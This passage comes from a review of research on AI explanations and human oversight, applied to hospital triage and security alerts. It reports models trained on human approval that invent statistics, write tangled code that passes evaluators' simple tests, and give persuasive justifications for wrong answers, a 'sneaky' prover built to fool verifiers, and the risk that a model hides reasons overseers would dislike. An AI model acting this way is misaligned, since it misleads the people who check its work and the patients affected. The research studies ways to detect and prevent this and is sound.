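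In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system of this kind, which showed how strongly each piece of evidence supported or weakened a hypothesis. People made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations or with explanations alone, and they relied on the AI less. Underreliance was slightly higher than with recommendations.

Miller acknowledges that this approach takes more effort and that people may like it less. It best suits important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore, while recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, gives similar advice. Staff in a crowded emergency department make important decisions but have little time to explore them.

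Any ranked list is also a recommendation, because somebody has to be at the top. To avoid this, the software could list patients by arrival time and show the evidence of each patient's urgency beside their name. This idea is an inference from Miller's proposal. It would sacrifice much of the speed that makes a ranked list useful.

### Explanations and the documents behind them

If people can easily see the evidence, the wording of an explanation may matter less. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that is also in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. In the experiment, 208 people saw eight claims, each with a language model's true-or-false verdict and a percentage for its certainty. The verdict was wrong for half the claims.

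One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict on the same screen. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
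| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Said they used the evidence | 71% | 65% | 68% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. Overall, participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of decisions, the AI's explanation in 51.8% and its verdict in 41.1%. People who trusted the AI less used the evidence more.

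All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas most people in Kim and colleagues' study never followed a link. Putting the documents on the same screen probably helped, though the tasks differed in other ways too. Explanations also seem to have replaced some of the reading. This did no measurable harm here, but it could if an explanation left out a fact that would have changed the reader's mind.

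Every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced overreliance. Participants could also reject a verdict without finding the right answer. Nurses can't choose "do more research" for every patient, and when they keep two patients in their current order in the queue, they are still deciding who goes first.

These experiments partly support the idea that timing and format matter more than wording. The meal experiment is the best evidence for timing, because people caught more errors with the same explanations. But Agudo and colleagues found no lasting benefit from judging first, and ChatGPT-5's explanations of all four answers to logic questions show that content can matter a great deal. Researchers would have to vary timing, format and wording in one experiment to compare their effects directly.

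### Writing down the reasons

Another possible safeguard is to ask operators to write down their reasons, which could make them think and would leave a record for others to check. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested how well experts can do this, with 12 analysts at a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks. Each analyst reviewed six real cases from their own workplace, with about five minutes per case to decide whether the alarms were true or false and explain why. They had their usual tools but no AI.

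The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%), but only 22 of those 60 came with a correct explanation (37%). Another 35 had a wrong or vague explanation, and three had none. The paper also gives a figure of 39%, which leaves out the three blanks. (Its case-by-case results add up to 23 correct explanations, a difference of one.)

In one case, 11 analysts recognised that alarms about software developers' network traffic were false, but only one adequately explained why. Some of the right decisions may have been lucky guesses. Overall, the analysts gave nine wrong answers and skipped three. If all nine wrong answers were coin-toss guesses, we would expect about nine of the right answers to be guesses too. Even then, more than half of the other 51 right decisions would lack a correct explanation.

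The reviewers rejected explanations such as "this is suspicious" because these would not help another analyst. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. More experienced or confident analysts didn't reliably give better explanations.

The study suggests how to treat notes that explain overrides, although it didn't involve overriding an AI. A supervisor who reversed every override with a weak note would probably reverse many good decisions. Asking for something another person can check, such as "B is grey and sweating" or the log entry that raised a doubt, would be safer than asking for a full account of the operator's reasoning. Miller recommends recording the evidence for and against a decision, including evidence that the system didn't have, and the alternatives that the person rejected.

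If operators have to write a note only when they override the AI, agreeing is easier. Allegheny's hotline workers were most likely to follow wrong scores on calls where disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. A hospital could reduce this problem by also asking for notes on a random sample of accepted orderings. Moosmann and colleagues had no group that decided without explaining, so it is unknown whether writing notes would improve the decisions.

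The results are also a reason not to train a model on operators' stated reasons. Keeping only the notes from correct decisions would not solve the problem, because 35 of those 57 explanations were wrong or vague. A model trained on them could learn to give reasons that sound like an analyst's but don't identify what caused the alarm. Developers could train on the decisions once they knew the outcomes, and on the reasons only after checking them against the records.

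### What security analysts ask for

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24. The interviewees wanted a short summary, the main signs of an attack and clear next steps. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations," one said. They also wanted local context, such as the importance of the affected machine or similar past incidents, with technical detail available on request.

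Moosmann and colleagues observed that their analysts often complained of missing information that was available in the logs or the company's equipment database. Showing this local context beside the alarm would also help them, probably more than rewording the explanation.

Analysts' preferences are a less reliable guide to catching errors. The analysts Rastogi and colleagues studied were willing to accept less accurate AI output if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Giving them the explanations they want could therefore make them more likely to follow wrong alerts, though the study didn't measure this. The analysts also asked for next steps, which conflicts with Miller's proposal to leave out recommendations.

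### Judging first in a long queue

Rastogi and colleagues cite research that security teams receive an average of 3,832 alerts a day and ignore 62% of them. If each judgment took five minutes, operators would need about 320 hours to judge a day's alerts before seeing the AI's ranking. Buçinca and colleagues suggested in 2021 that systems use cognitive forcing, such as asking for a judgment first, only in the small share of cases where it seems likely to improve the decision.

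The following procedure for a long queue is an inference from the studies in this section, and nobody has tested it:

1. The operator names the few items that already seem most urgent before seeing the AI's ranking. A nurse could do this for patients seen on arrival.
2. The system hides its ranking of a small number of other items until the operator has judged them. These include pairs that the AI found hard to separate and a random sample from the bottom of the list.
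3. The system records these judgments, then shows its ranking. Where the two disagree, it shows the evidence for both orders on the same screen.
4. If they still disagree and a mistake could be serious, a second person decides, ideally before learning which order came from the AI.

The random sample matters because an AI can be confident and wrong, and operators rarely look at the bottom of a list. But it can't catch every urgent patient or attack. If four urgent alerts are wrongly ranked near the bottom and the operator checks a random tenth of that part of the list, the chance of finding at least one is about 34%. Over many shifts, though, the samples would show how often the system makes this mistake.

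Recording the first judgment would also show when operators changed their minds and whether they were right to do so. The TriageGO study lacked this information.

Hiding the AI's view can cause harm if it delays help. If the system detects a likely cardiac arrest or an attack in progress, it should alert the operator immediately.

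## Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

If nurses record their own first choice of patient before seeing the system's reasons, a hospital can use those records to test the reasons. Zhu and colleagues built their balanced score on a similar comparison, but they applied it to language models' answers to mathematics problems and factual questions, not to orderings.

### Four groups of judgments

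A rater, who can be a person or another language model, sees a question and an answer and judges whether the answer is right. The rater then judges again with the model's justification on view. The score sorts the answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the first judgment was right, and averages the second judgments over the groups:

balanced verifiability = (w₁ + w₂ + r₁ + r₂) / 4

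Each variable is the share of a group of answers that the rater judges correctly when given the justification. The variable w₁ covers wrong answers the rater first accepted, w₂ covers wrong answers first rejected, r₁ covers right answers first rejected, and r₂ covers right answers first accepted.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a rater accepts every answer after reading its justification:

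| Group | Answers | Judged correctly with the justification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, first accepted | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, first rejected | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, first rejected | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Right, first accepted | 80 | 80 | 1 |

The rater is correct 90% of the time but scores only (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A rater who ignores the justifications and repeats every first judgment also scores 0.5, because the shares are then 0, 1, 0 and 1.

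A rater can score above 0.5 without any help from the justifications. For example, a rater who ignored them, rethought each question, and was right 80% of the time in every group would score 0.8. The score is therefore most useful for comparing two kinds of justification with the same raters, or for comparing justifications with a second look at the questions without new information.

### Students and language-model raters

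Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters for most of their results, so they first compared the models with human raters. They recruited 19 university students who had passed a test of checking mathematical solutions. Each student judged answers to 16 different problems from a pool of 40 competition problems, eight without justifications and eight with them. Half the answers in the pool were wrong.

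The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. There were only about 140 judgments in each condition, so the difference has a margin of error of roughly nine points, and the justifications could have helped a little or lowered accuracy substantially. These students were also good at checking answers unaided, so justifications had less room to help. Both averages combine judgments of correct and incorrect answers, so they don't show whether students missed more errors when they had a justification.

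Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged the same 40 answers. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the students, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the raters saw | Students correct | Models correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, models replying at once | 83.6% | 55.0% | 0.065 |
| Answer only, models reasoning first | 83.6% | 85.0% | 0.481 |
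| Answer and justification, models replying at once | 80.9% | 84.8% | 0.501 |

The researchers chose the method in the second row for first judgments and the one in the third row for second judgments. They describe the agreement as high, but by a common rule of thumb, values around 0.5 are moderate. Nobody compared the model raters with people on factual questions, so the results for those questions have weaker support.

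### Preference training and stronger models

To see how training affects justifications, the researchers scored two small open models, Tulu and OLMo, at successive stages. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers. Preference training, here by a method called direct preference optimization, shows it pairs of answers with one marked as better and makes the better one more likely. Here are Tulu's results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems:

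| Stage | Answers right | Wrong, first accepted | Wrong, first rejected | Right, first rejected | Right, first accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.4% | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 | 0.737 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.9% | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 0.854 |
| Preference training | 82.2% | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 | 0.823 |
| Released model | 88.2% | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 | 0.839 |

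Preference training made the model much more accurate, but raters caught only 60.2% of the wrong answers they had first accepted, down from 71.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes all answers more fluent, which removes clues that something is wrong.

The evidence for that fall is weak. The paper reports 0.656 for the released Tulu model on this group in the results above but 0.506 in a separate comparison of models on the same test, and the gap between those figures is bigger than the fall. The wrong answers also come from different questions at each stage. Once a model has stopped making easy mistakes, raters would find its remaining mistakes harder to catch however the model explained them.

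A more consistent pattern appears when preference training is compared with the stage before it, across both models and four tests. In all eight comparisons, raters caught fewer of the wrong answers they had initially rejected and accepted more of the right answers they had initially rejected. The gain on right answers was usually larger than the loss on wrong ones, so the balanced score rose in six of the eight. A developer who looked only at that score would have missed that raters were catching fewer errors.

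Stronger models often had lower scores. DeepSeek-V3 got 95.9% of the arithmetic problems right but scored 0.569, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 got 77.9% right and scored 0.804. DeepSeek-V3 made so few errors that its wrong-answer groups were tiny, but the same pattern appeared on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, where errors were common. Grok-4 answered 28% of the MMLU questions wrongly, and raters caught 7% of the errors they had first accepted and 20% of those they had first rejected. For Tulu, they caught 32% and 84%, respectively.

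Llama 4 Maverick was an exception. It got 90.3% of the competition problems right, and its score of 0.833 on them was the highest of the seven models. So an accurate model can write justifications that expose its mistakes. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study doesn't show whether the pattern holds for the far stronger models now in use.

### Rewarding approval

Developers often train models on human approval, and there is reason to expect persuasive errors from this because the training reward can differ from what developers want. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: what developers want, such as a correct answer; the rating that a busy person gives; and the prediction of a reward model, a program trained to imitate such ratings. Developers usually train on the reward model's predictions because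 human ratings are expensive.

Suppose people approve 90% of right answers, 40% of clumsy wrong ones and 65% of polished wrong ones. A model gets the most approval by answering correctly when it can. When it can't, the only way to get more approval is to polish its argument, and training will push the approval rate for its wrong answers from 40% towards 65%.

Wen and colleagues tested this with people on two tasks. In one, 35 evaluators read a model's choice between two answers to a question about a long story, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The researchers tried two reward models for the story task, one trained on ratings of such arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests.

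| | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The researchers calculated these rates only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the questions stayed the same, unlike in the comparison of Tulu's stages. Evaluators also kept up their effort, using their full three minutes on the stories and writing slightly more tests for the programs.

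The trained story model invented statistics and picked passages that seemed to support its choice. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own simple tests, although in one example its program failed far more of the full test set than the original model's did.

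Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the story task. The training software had cut each story to its opening, so the model could not answer 86 to 88% of the questions from the text it received. The reward model received none of the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

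Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and whole stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward rising while accuracy fell. With the newer model and the stories cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. The original effect therefore depended on more than the missing text.

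*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues defend their setup. They say that training software commonly cuts text short, and that hiding the story imitated people who have no time to check a long document. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and add that products trained on users' feedback have already misled people. The critics reran one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people.

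The human results still show that people can fail to notice when a model has become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, but they no longer show that ordinary training causes this change. A hospital could make much the same mistake as the faulty setup by having staff rate a triage system's reasons without opening the patients' records. The staff could then reward only how plausible the reasons sound.

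### Rewriting the justification

Zhu and colleagues then tried to raise the score by rewriting the justifications without changing the answers. Three rewrites changed only the style, and two added information. The table gives the lowest and highest change in the score among three small models.

| Rewrite | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MATH500 (competition problems) | MMLU (academic facts) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
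|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to −0.017 | −0.010 to +0.030 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Formal wording | −0.040 to −0.015 | −0.003 to +0.028 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Shorter | −0.080 to −0.058 | −0.017 to +0.020 | 0 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Comparison with other solutions | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
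| Outside fact-check | – | – | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Restyling a justification gives the rater nothing new to check, and on arithmetic it led raters to catch fewer errors for every model. With Llama 3.1, raters caught 56% of the wrong answers they had first accepted before restyling, and between 37% and 38% with each of the three styles. The rewriting may have removed signs of a mistake.

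The comparison method, which the researchers call reflect-and-rephrase, compares the chosen solution with several others to the same problem. If most of them reach 36 and the chosen one reaches 42, a model looks for the step where they differ, then rewrites the justification to make the doubtful step visible. For Tulu's arithmetic, this raised the share of errors that raters caught after first accepting them from 42% to 61%. The method can also make right answers harder to recognise. On the competition problems, raters recognised 68% of the right answers from Llama 3.1 that they had first rejected, instead of 73%.

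This works only if the solutions disagree when one of them is wrong. Several samples can repeat the same false claim about history or medicine, which may be why the method failed on factual questions. A triage system that adds up fixed weights would produce the same ordering every time. Its designers would need a second system, built differently or trained on other data, to get any disagreement.

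For factual questions, the researchers split each justification into separate claims and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mark each one as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The rewritten justification had notes beside the doubtful claims. The score rose for all three models on both tests. But the checker had also seen the questions and could probably have answered many of them itself, so some of the gain may have come from raters deferring to a better model. In a hospital, software could instead check every reading quoted in the justification against the patient's record. That would catch a misread pulse, but it wouldn't show whether the system had given a correctly read pulse too much weight.

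Only language models rated the rewritten justifications, so it remains to be seen whether people would catch more errors with them.

### Why stated confidence did not help

An alternative is to have the model use hesitant language when its confidence is low. Zhu and colleagues estimated confidence in each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, a confidence score it reported, and the probability it assigned to the statement that its answer was correct. They then rewrote the least confident answers in hesitant language, varying the share they rewrote from none to all.

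In most cases the best choice was to hedge every answer or none, and the gain was usually below 0.02. Hedging only the doubtful answers should have worked best if the models' confidence tracked correctness, so their confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were wrong.

Preference training may be partly responsible. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model that checked its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before preference training and about 45% afterwards. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that a small model's confidence was well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, but less so after preference training or reinforcement learning. When a model is well calibrated, answers it rates at 80% are right about 80% of the time. Stating confidence did not help the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, but it might therefore help better-calibrated ones.

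Choosing among several answers by confidence had a similar weakness. When the researchers picked whichever of Llama 3.1's five answers the model rated most likely to be true, accuracy on the competition problems rose by four points, but the verifiability score fell by 0.05.

### Training against a weaker checker

The rewrites do not change the answering model. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model at OpenAI to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. To show why this might be necessary, they first rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unreadable, and people found them harder to judge.

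Their alternative is a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it tries to write wrong ones that the verifier also accepts. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, with the correct answers known, and learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
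2. The prover trains against the new verifier in both roles.

The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for that problem. A below-average solution gets a fixed penalty. An above-average solution gains its margin over the average if it fits the prover's role and loses that margin if it doesn't. So a helpful prover that writes a wrong solution scoring 0.4 above the average loses 0.4, whereas a reward for approval alone would give it 0.4.

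The researchers also ran the game with approval as the only reward. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. By then, the verifier was approving mostly nonsense or well-disguised mistakes.

To test whether solutions written for a small model were easier for people too, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgments. Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as the original model's, which had imitated human-written mathematics but got fewer answers right. An earlier pilot suggested that the sneaky solutions became harder to catch, though the researchers warn that its design was flawed.

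Verifiers with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked, but training became unstable with much smaller ones. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, at about 60% versus 80% according to a later account. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. They suggested having one model solve the problem and a second write up the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. The second model, called the translator, must keep the first model's answer. A higher verifier score raises the translator's reward if that answer is right and lowers it if the answer is wrong, so training favors less convincing solutions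 for wrong answers.

The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the model that solved the problems and only 22.3% for an ordinary game. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary game didn't let the prover reason before writing its solution, which may partly explain its low accuracy. They also used much weaker models than Kirchner and colleagues, and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

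All of this training requires known correct answers. For most pairs of patients, nobody knows the correct order with nearly as much certainty as the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a verifier trained on past triage decisions would learn to accept whatever resembled them. The methods also reward solutions that are easy to check, whether or not they are faithful.

### Scoring pairs of patients

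The balanced score can be applied to an ordering if each pair of patients counts as one question. The nurse sees both records and the system's order, and accepts or reverses that order. The nurse then sees the system's reasons and decides again.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a system orders 160 of 200 pairs correctly. Before seeing any reasons, nurses accept 140 of the right orders and 25 of the 40 wrong ones. They reject the other 15 wrong orders, so they are right on 155 pairs.

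| Group | Pairs | Right after persuasive reasons | Right after checkable reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order, first accepted | 25 | 1 (4%) | 10 (40%) |
| Wrong order, first reversed | 15 | 3 (20%) | 12 (80%) |
| Right order, first reversed | 20 | 18 (90%) | 14 (70%) |
| Right order, first accepted | 140 | 140 (100%) | 126 (90%) |
| All pairs | 200 | 162 (81%) | 162 (81%) |
| Balanced score | | 0.535 | 0.70 |

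Nurses ended with 162 pairs in the right order with either kind of reason, so overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. The balanced score shows that nurses corrected 22 of the 40 wrong orders with the checkable reasons and only four with the persuasive ones.

However, a higher balanced score doesn't always mean more patients in the right order. If the system ordered 95% of pairs correctly and the percentages within each group stayed the same, nurses would end with about 94% right after persuasive reasons and 86% after checkable ones, compared with 95% if they accepted everything. The checkable reasons would be worth having only if missing a wrong order did much more harm than reversing a right one, which is possible when one patient is about to collapse. A hospital should therefore use all four percentages to decide how much each kind of mistake matters, instead of relying on an average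 that weights them equally.

The hardest part is establishing which order was right. Patients' outcomes are an imperfect guide because the order itself affects who gets worse. A panel of senior clinicians could judge the records without seeing the system's order, and the test could use only pairs on which they clearly agree. Researchers could also plant errors, for example by giving the system a false reading so that it reverses an order the panel agreed on. Without planted errors, the groups may be too small. In the example, the smallest group has 15 pairs, so its 80% result would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

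Pairs from one waiting list share patients, so a single misjudged patient can produce many wrong pairs. Drawing pairs from many lists would be better. A third group of nurses should make the second judgment without seeing any reasons, to show how much people improve just by looking again.

To check a whole list, nurses could verify a random sample of the facts behind it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) derives the conditions under which such checks justify accepting a claim, even if the person checking sometimes makes mistakes. In its example, an organiser checks a conference timetable by picking requirements at random and comparing each with fixed records. If five of the 20 patients on a list have a wrong reading, checking five patients at random would find at least one error about 81% of the time. If only one patient has a wrong reading, the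 chance is 25%. Zhang and colleagues have so far run simulations only with language models.

The test should record the order nurses finally choose as well as whether they agree with the system's reasons. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They agreed less with the planted errors than with correct ratings, and noticed larger errors more often, but they rarely changed their own ratings.

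## Training a model to name what changed its decision

A justification can be easy to check and still leave out what put patient A first. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues address this by rewarding a language model for naming what changed its decision. They insert a phrase, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the phrase. This counterfactual test doesn't require knowing how the model works inside.

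### The reward

Suppose a model compares two patients' records and puts B first. Someone then adds "arrived by ambulance" to A's record, and the model puts A first. Nothing else has changed, so a faithful explanation of A's place must mention the ambulance. A's worrying heart tracing can't be the whole reason, because it was already in the record when B came first.

The reward for each explanation is 1 or 0:

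| | Phrase changed the order | Phrase didn't change the order |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentions the ambulance | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation omits the ambulance | 0 | 1 |

Let I be 1 if the phrase changed the decision and M be 1 if the explanation mentions the phrase. The reward is 1 when M = I and 0 otherwise.

A faithful reason can still be a bad one, as with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk. A may have come by ambulance only because A has no car. The reward also checks only the inserted phrase, so an explanation that mentioned the ambulance and then invented a symptom would still earn 1.

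When language models compare people, their explanations can leave out factors that changed the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders but kept their ages and skills the same, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. It never gave gender as a reason in its explanations.

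In Cheah and colleagues' training, the model makes its decision, then writes 16 explanations of it. Training makes the explanations with above-average rewards more likely. If all 16 omit the phrase, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

### Faithfulness as a correlation

To evaluate the trained models, the researchers calculated the correlation between I and M over many insertions. This measure comes from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025). An older test counted only how often explanations mentioned influential phrases, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input.

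When half the insertions are influential, the formula is:

correlation = (h − f) / √((h + f)(2 − h − f))

Here h is the share of influential phrases that the explanations mention, and f is the share of other phrases that they mention. The table applies the formula to four invented models, each tested on 100 insertions of each kind.

| Model's habit | Influential phrases mentioned | Other phrases mentioned | Average reward | Correlation |
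|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions everything | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mentions nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Usually right | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Cautious | 60 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

(Strictly, the correlation is undefined in the first two rows because M never varies, but Cheah and colleagues count it as zero.)

They kept the two kinds of insertion equally common so that a model couldn't earn high rewards by staying silent. In practice, most insertions have no effect. On one dataset, Siegel and colleagues found that only 1.4% of random insertions changed a large model's answer. At that rate, the "usually right" model's correlation would fall from 0.60 to 0.17, and only about 5 in 100 of the phrases it mentioned would have changed the answer. A triage record also contains many details that don't affect the order, so balanced tests probably overstate how informative each mention would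 be.

### Results for two small models

Cheah and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 with about eight billion parameters. The training questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, or what someone in an everyday social situation would do. They used two other datasets, on common sense and on factual questions that take several steps, only for testing.

One type of insertion added a random descriptive word, such as "secretly", where the grammar allowed it. The other added somebody's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and always suggested a wrong answer. Each model was trained on one type and then tested on both. The table gives correlations.

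| Model and insertions tested | Before training | Trained on this type | Trained on the other type | New datasets, before | New datasets, trained on this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.178 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.208 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.057 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.069 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

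A model would get a correlation of 0.664 by mentioning 83% of the influential phrases and 17% of the others. The table supports consistent gains on new datasets only for opinions, though Cheah and colleagues make the claim more generally. Even for opinions, Qwen did far better than Llama. On random words, both models stayed close to zero.

Training on one type of insertion helped little with the other. The main exception is Llama's 0.178, which the paper's text describes as transfer from random words to opinions, but the paper's results table shows a model trained on opinions and tested on random words. A triage system trained to disclose the influence of a colleague's opinion might therefore still fail to disclose that of the ambulance.

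Opinions may also be easier because a simple rule works for them: mention the teacher whenever the answer matches the teacher's. The rule works because the suggested answer is always wrong, so a fairly accurate model would seldom choose it without the suggestion. A model could follow this rule without knowing what caused its decision. But the trained models didn't always follow it. In one published example, both models chose the answer that "my family" suggested and correctly didn't mention the family, because they would have chosen that answer anyway.

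### Detecting an influence without stating it

The researchers also tried a simpler kind of training. They showed each model an insertion and fine-tuned it to answer yes or no to whether the insertion had changed its decision. Qwen's answers came to correlate with the truth at 0.552 for random words and 0.592 for opinions. (The figures for Llama are hard to use, because the table shows each version doing best on the type it never trained on, which suggests a labelling mistake.)

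When asked to explain their decisions, these models still failed to mention the influences. They often gave stock answers, such as that the word had no effect. A likely reason is that the training rewarded only a "yes" or "no" in reply to a direct question about one phrase. To write a good explanation, a model has to pick out the phrase from everything else in the question and mention it unasked, and the fine-tuning gave it no practice at this. Training on whole explanations gave models this practice and also modestly improved their yes-or-no answers.

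Later work found a similar gap. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models learned to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, and the skill carried over to a kind of test they hadn't trained on. But training on open-ended explanations drawn from the same investigations gave a notable improvement in only one combination of model and test, according to the accompanying LessWrong post. A nurse could use the prediction skill by asking, "Would A still be first without the ambulance?" But the nurse would already have to suspect that the ambulance mattered, and software could answer more reliably by deleting the mention of the ambulance and running the model again.

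### Checks for gaming the reward

A model might earn the reward without becoming more faithful, for example by copying so much of the question into its explanation that the phrase is bound to appear. Cheah and colleagues measured how many of an explanation's words also appeared in the question, and found no significant increase in this overlap when the trained models correctly mentioned a phrase.

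The explanations did become shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence, which reduces the risk of naming an irrelevant phrase by accident. The researchers acknowledge that the shortening may also remove context a human overseer needs. A nurse, for example, might no longer see the points in B's favour.

Neither check covers what the explanation says about the phrase. In one example, Qwen had to decide whether a description of a man cycling implies that he is fixing his bike. It answered "no" by itself but "maybe" after reading that a colleague had chosen "maybe" (answer C). Before training, Qwen's explanation didn't mention the colleague. After training, Qwen gave much the same argument and added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This explanation earned the full reward, although it presents the colleague as merely agreeing with Qwen, when the colleague's opinion had changed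 Qwen's answer.

Another explanation earned the reward by mentioning the inserted word, "tutorially", even though it contradicted the decision. Llama answered that a man giving directions would want to make sure they were accurate. After training on random words, it explained this answer by saying that he wouldn't worry about whether they were accurate or "tutorially" organised. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of the correlation, warns that such measures don't penalise illogical explanations that contain the right words.

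Siegel and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that a model rewarded for both faithfulness and human approval will learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would dislike the real reason. In triage, it might readily disclose that a patient's arrival by ambulance changed its decision, but not that a patient's race did.

### Decisions that change during training

The rewards relied on labels calculated before training. A model's decisions can shift during training, so a phrase that once changed its answer may no longer do so. The correlation could then rise partly because the decisions had drifted towards the old labels. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not measure the drift or check whether the models still answered as accurately.

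Training can still work when the labels are outdated. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3 to say how its answer would change if they removed a cue, using labels based on its behaviour before training. They also penalised the model for drifting from that behaviour. Where the old label and the model's current behaviour disagreed, its statements matched the current behaviour between 63% and 82% of the time, depending on the task. Without the penalty, its statements matched the old labels better. The result may not apply to free-form explanations, since Guo and colleagues trained the model only to answer a direct question about a known cue.

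Random variation is a separate problem. Cheah and colleagues turned off random sampling when they collected the original decisions, but models can still react to trivial changes in wording, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warn. If "tutorially" changes an answer, a faithful explanation would have to name that nearly meaningless word. The operator would at least learn that the decision was unstable.

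### Fine-tuning on constructed explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, gave models examples of explanations to imitate. Nobody knows the truly faithful explanation of a model's decision, so they constructed ones that were likely to be faithful. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell:

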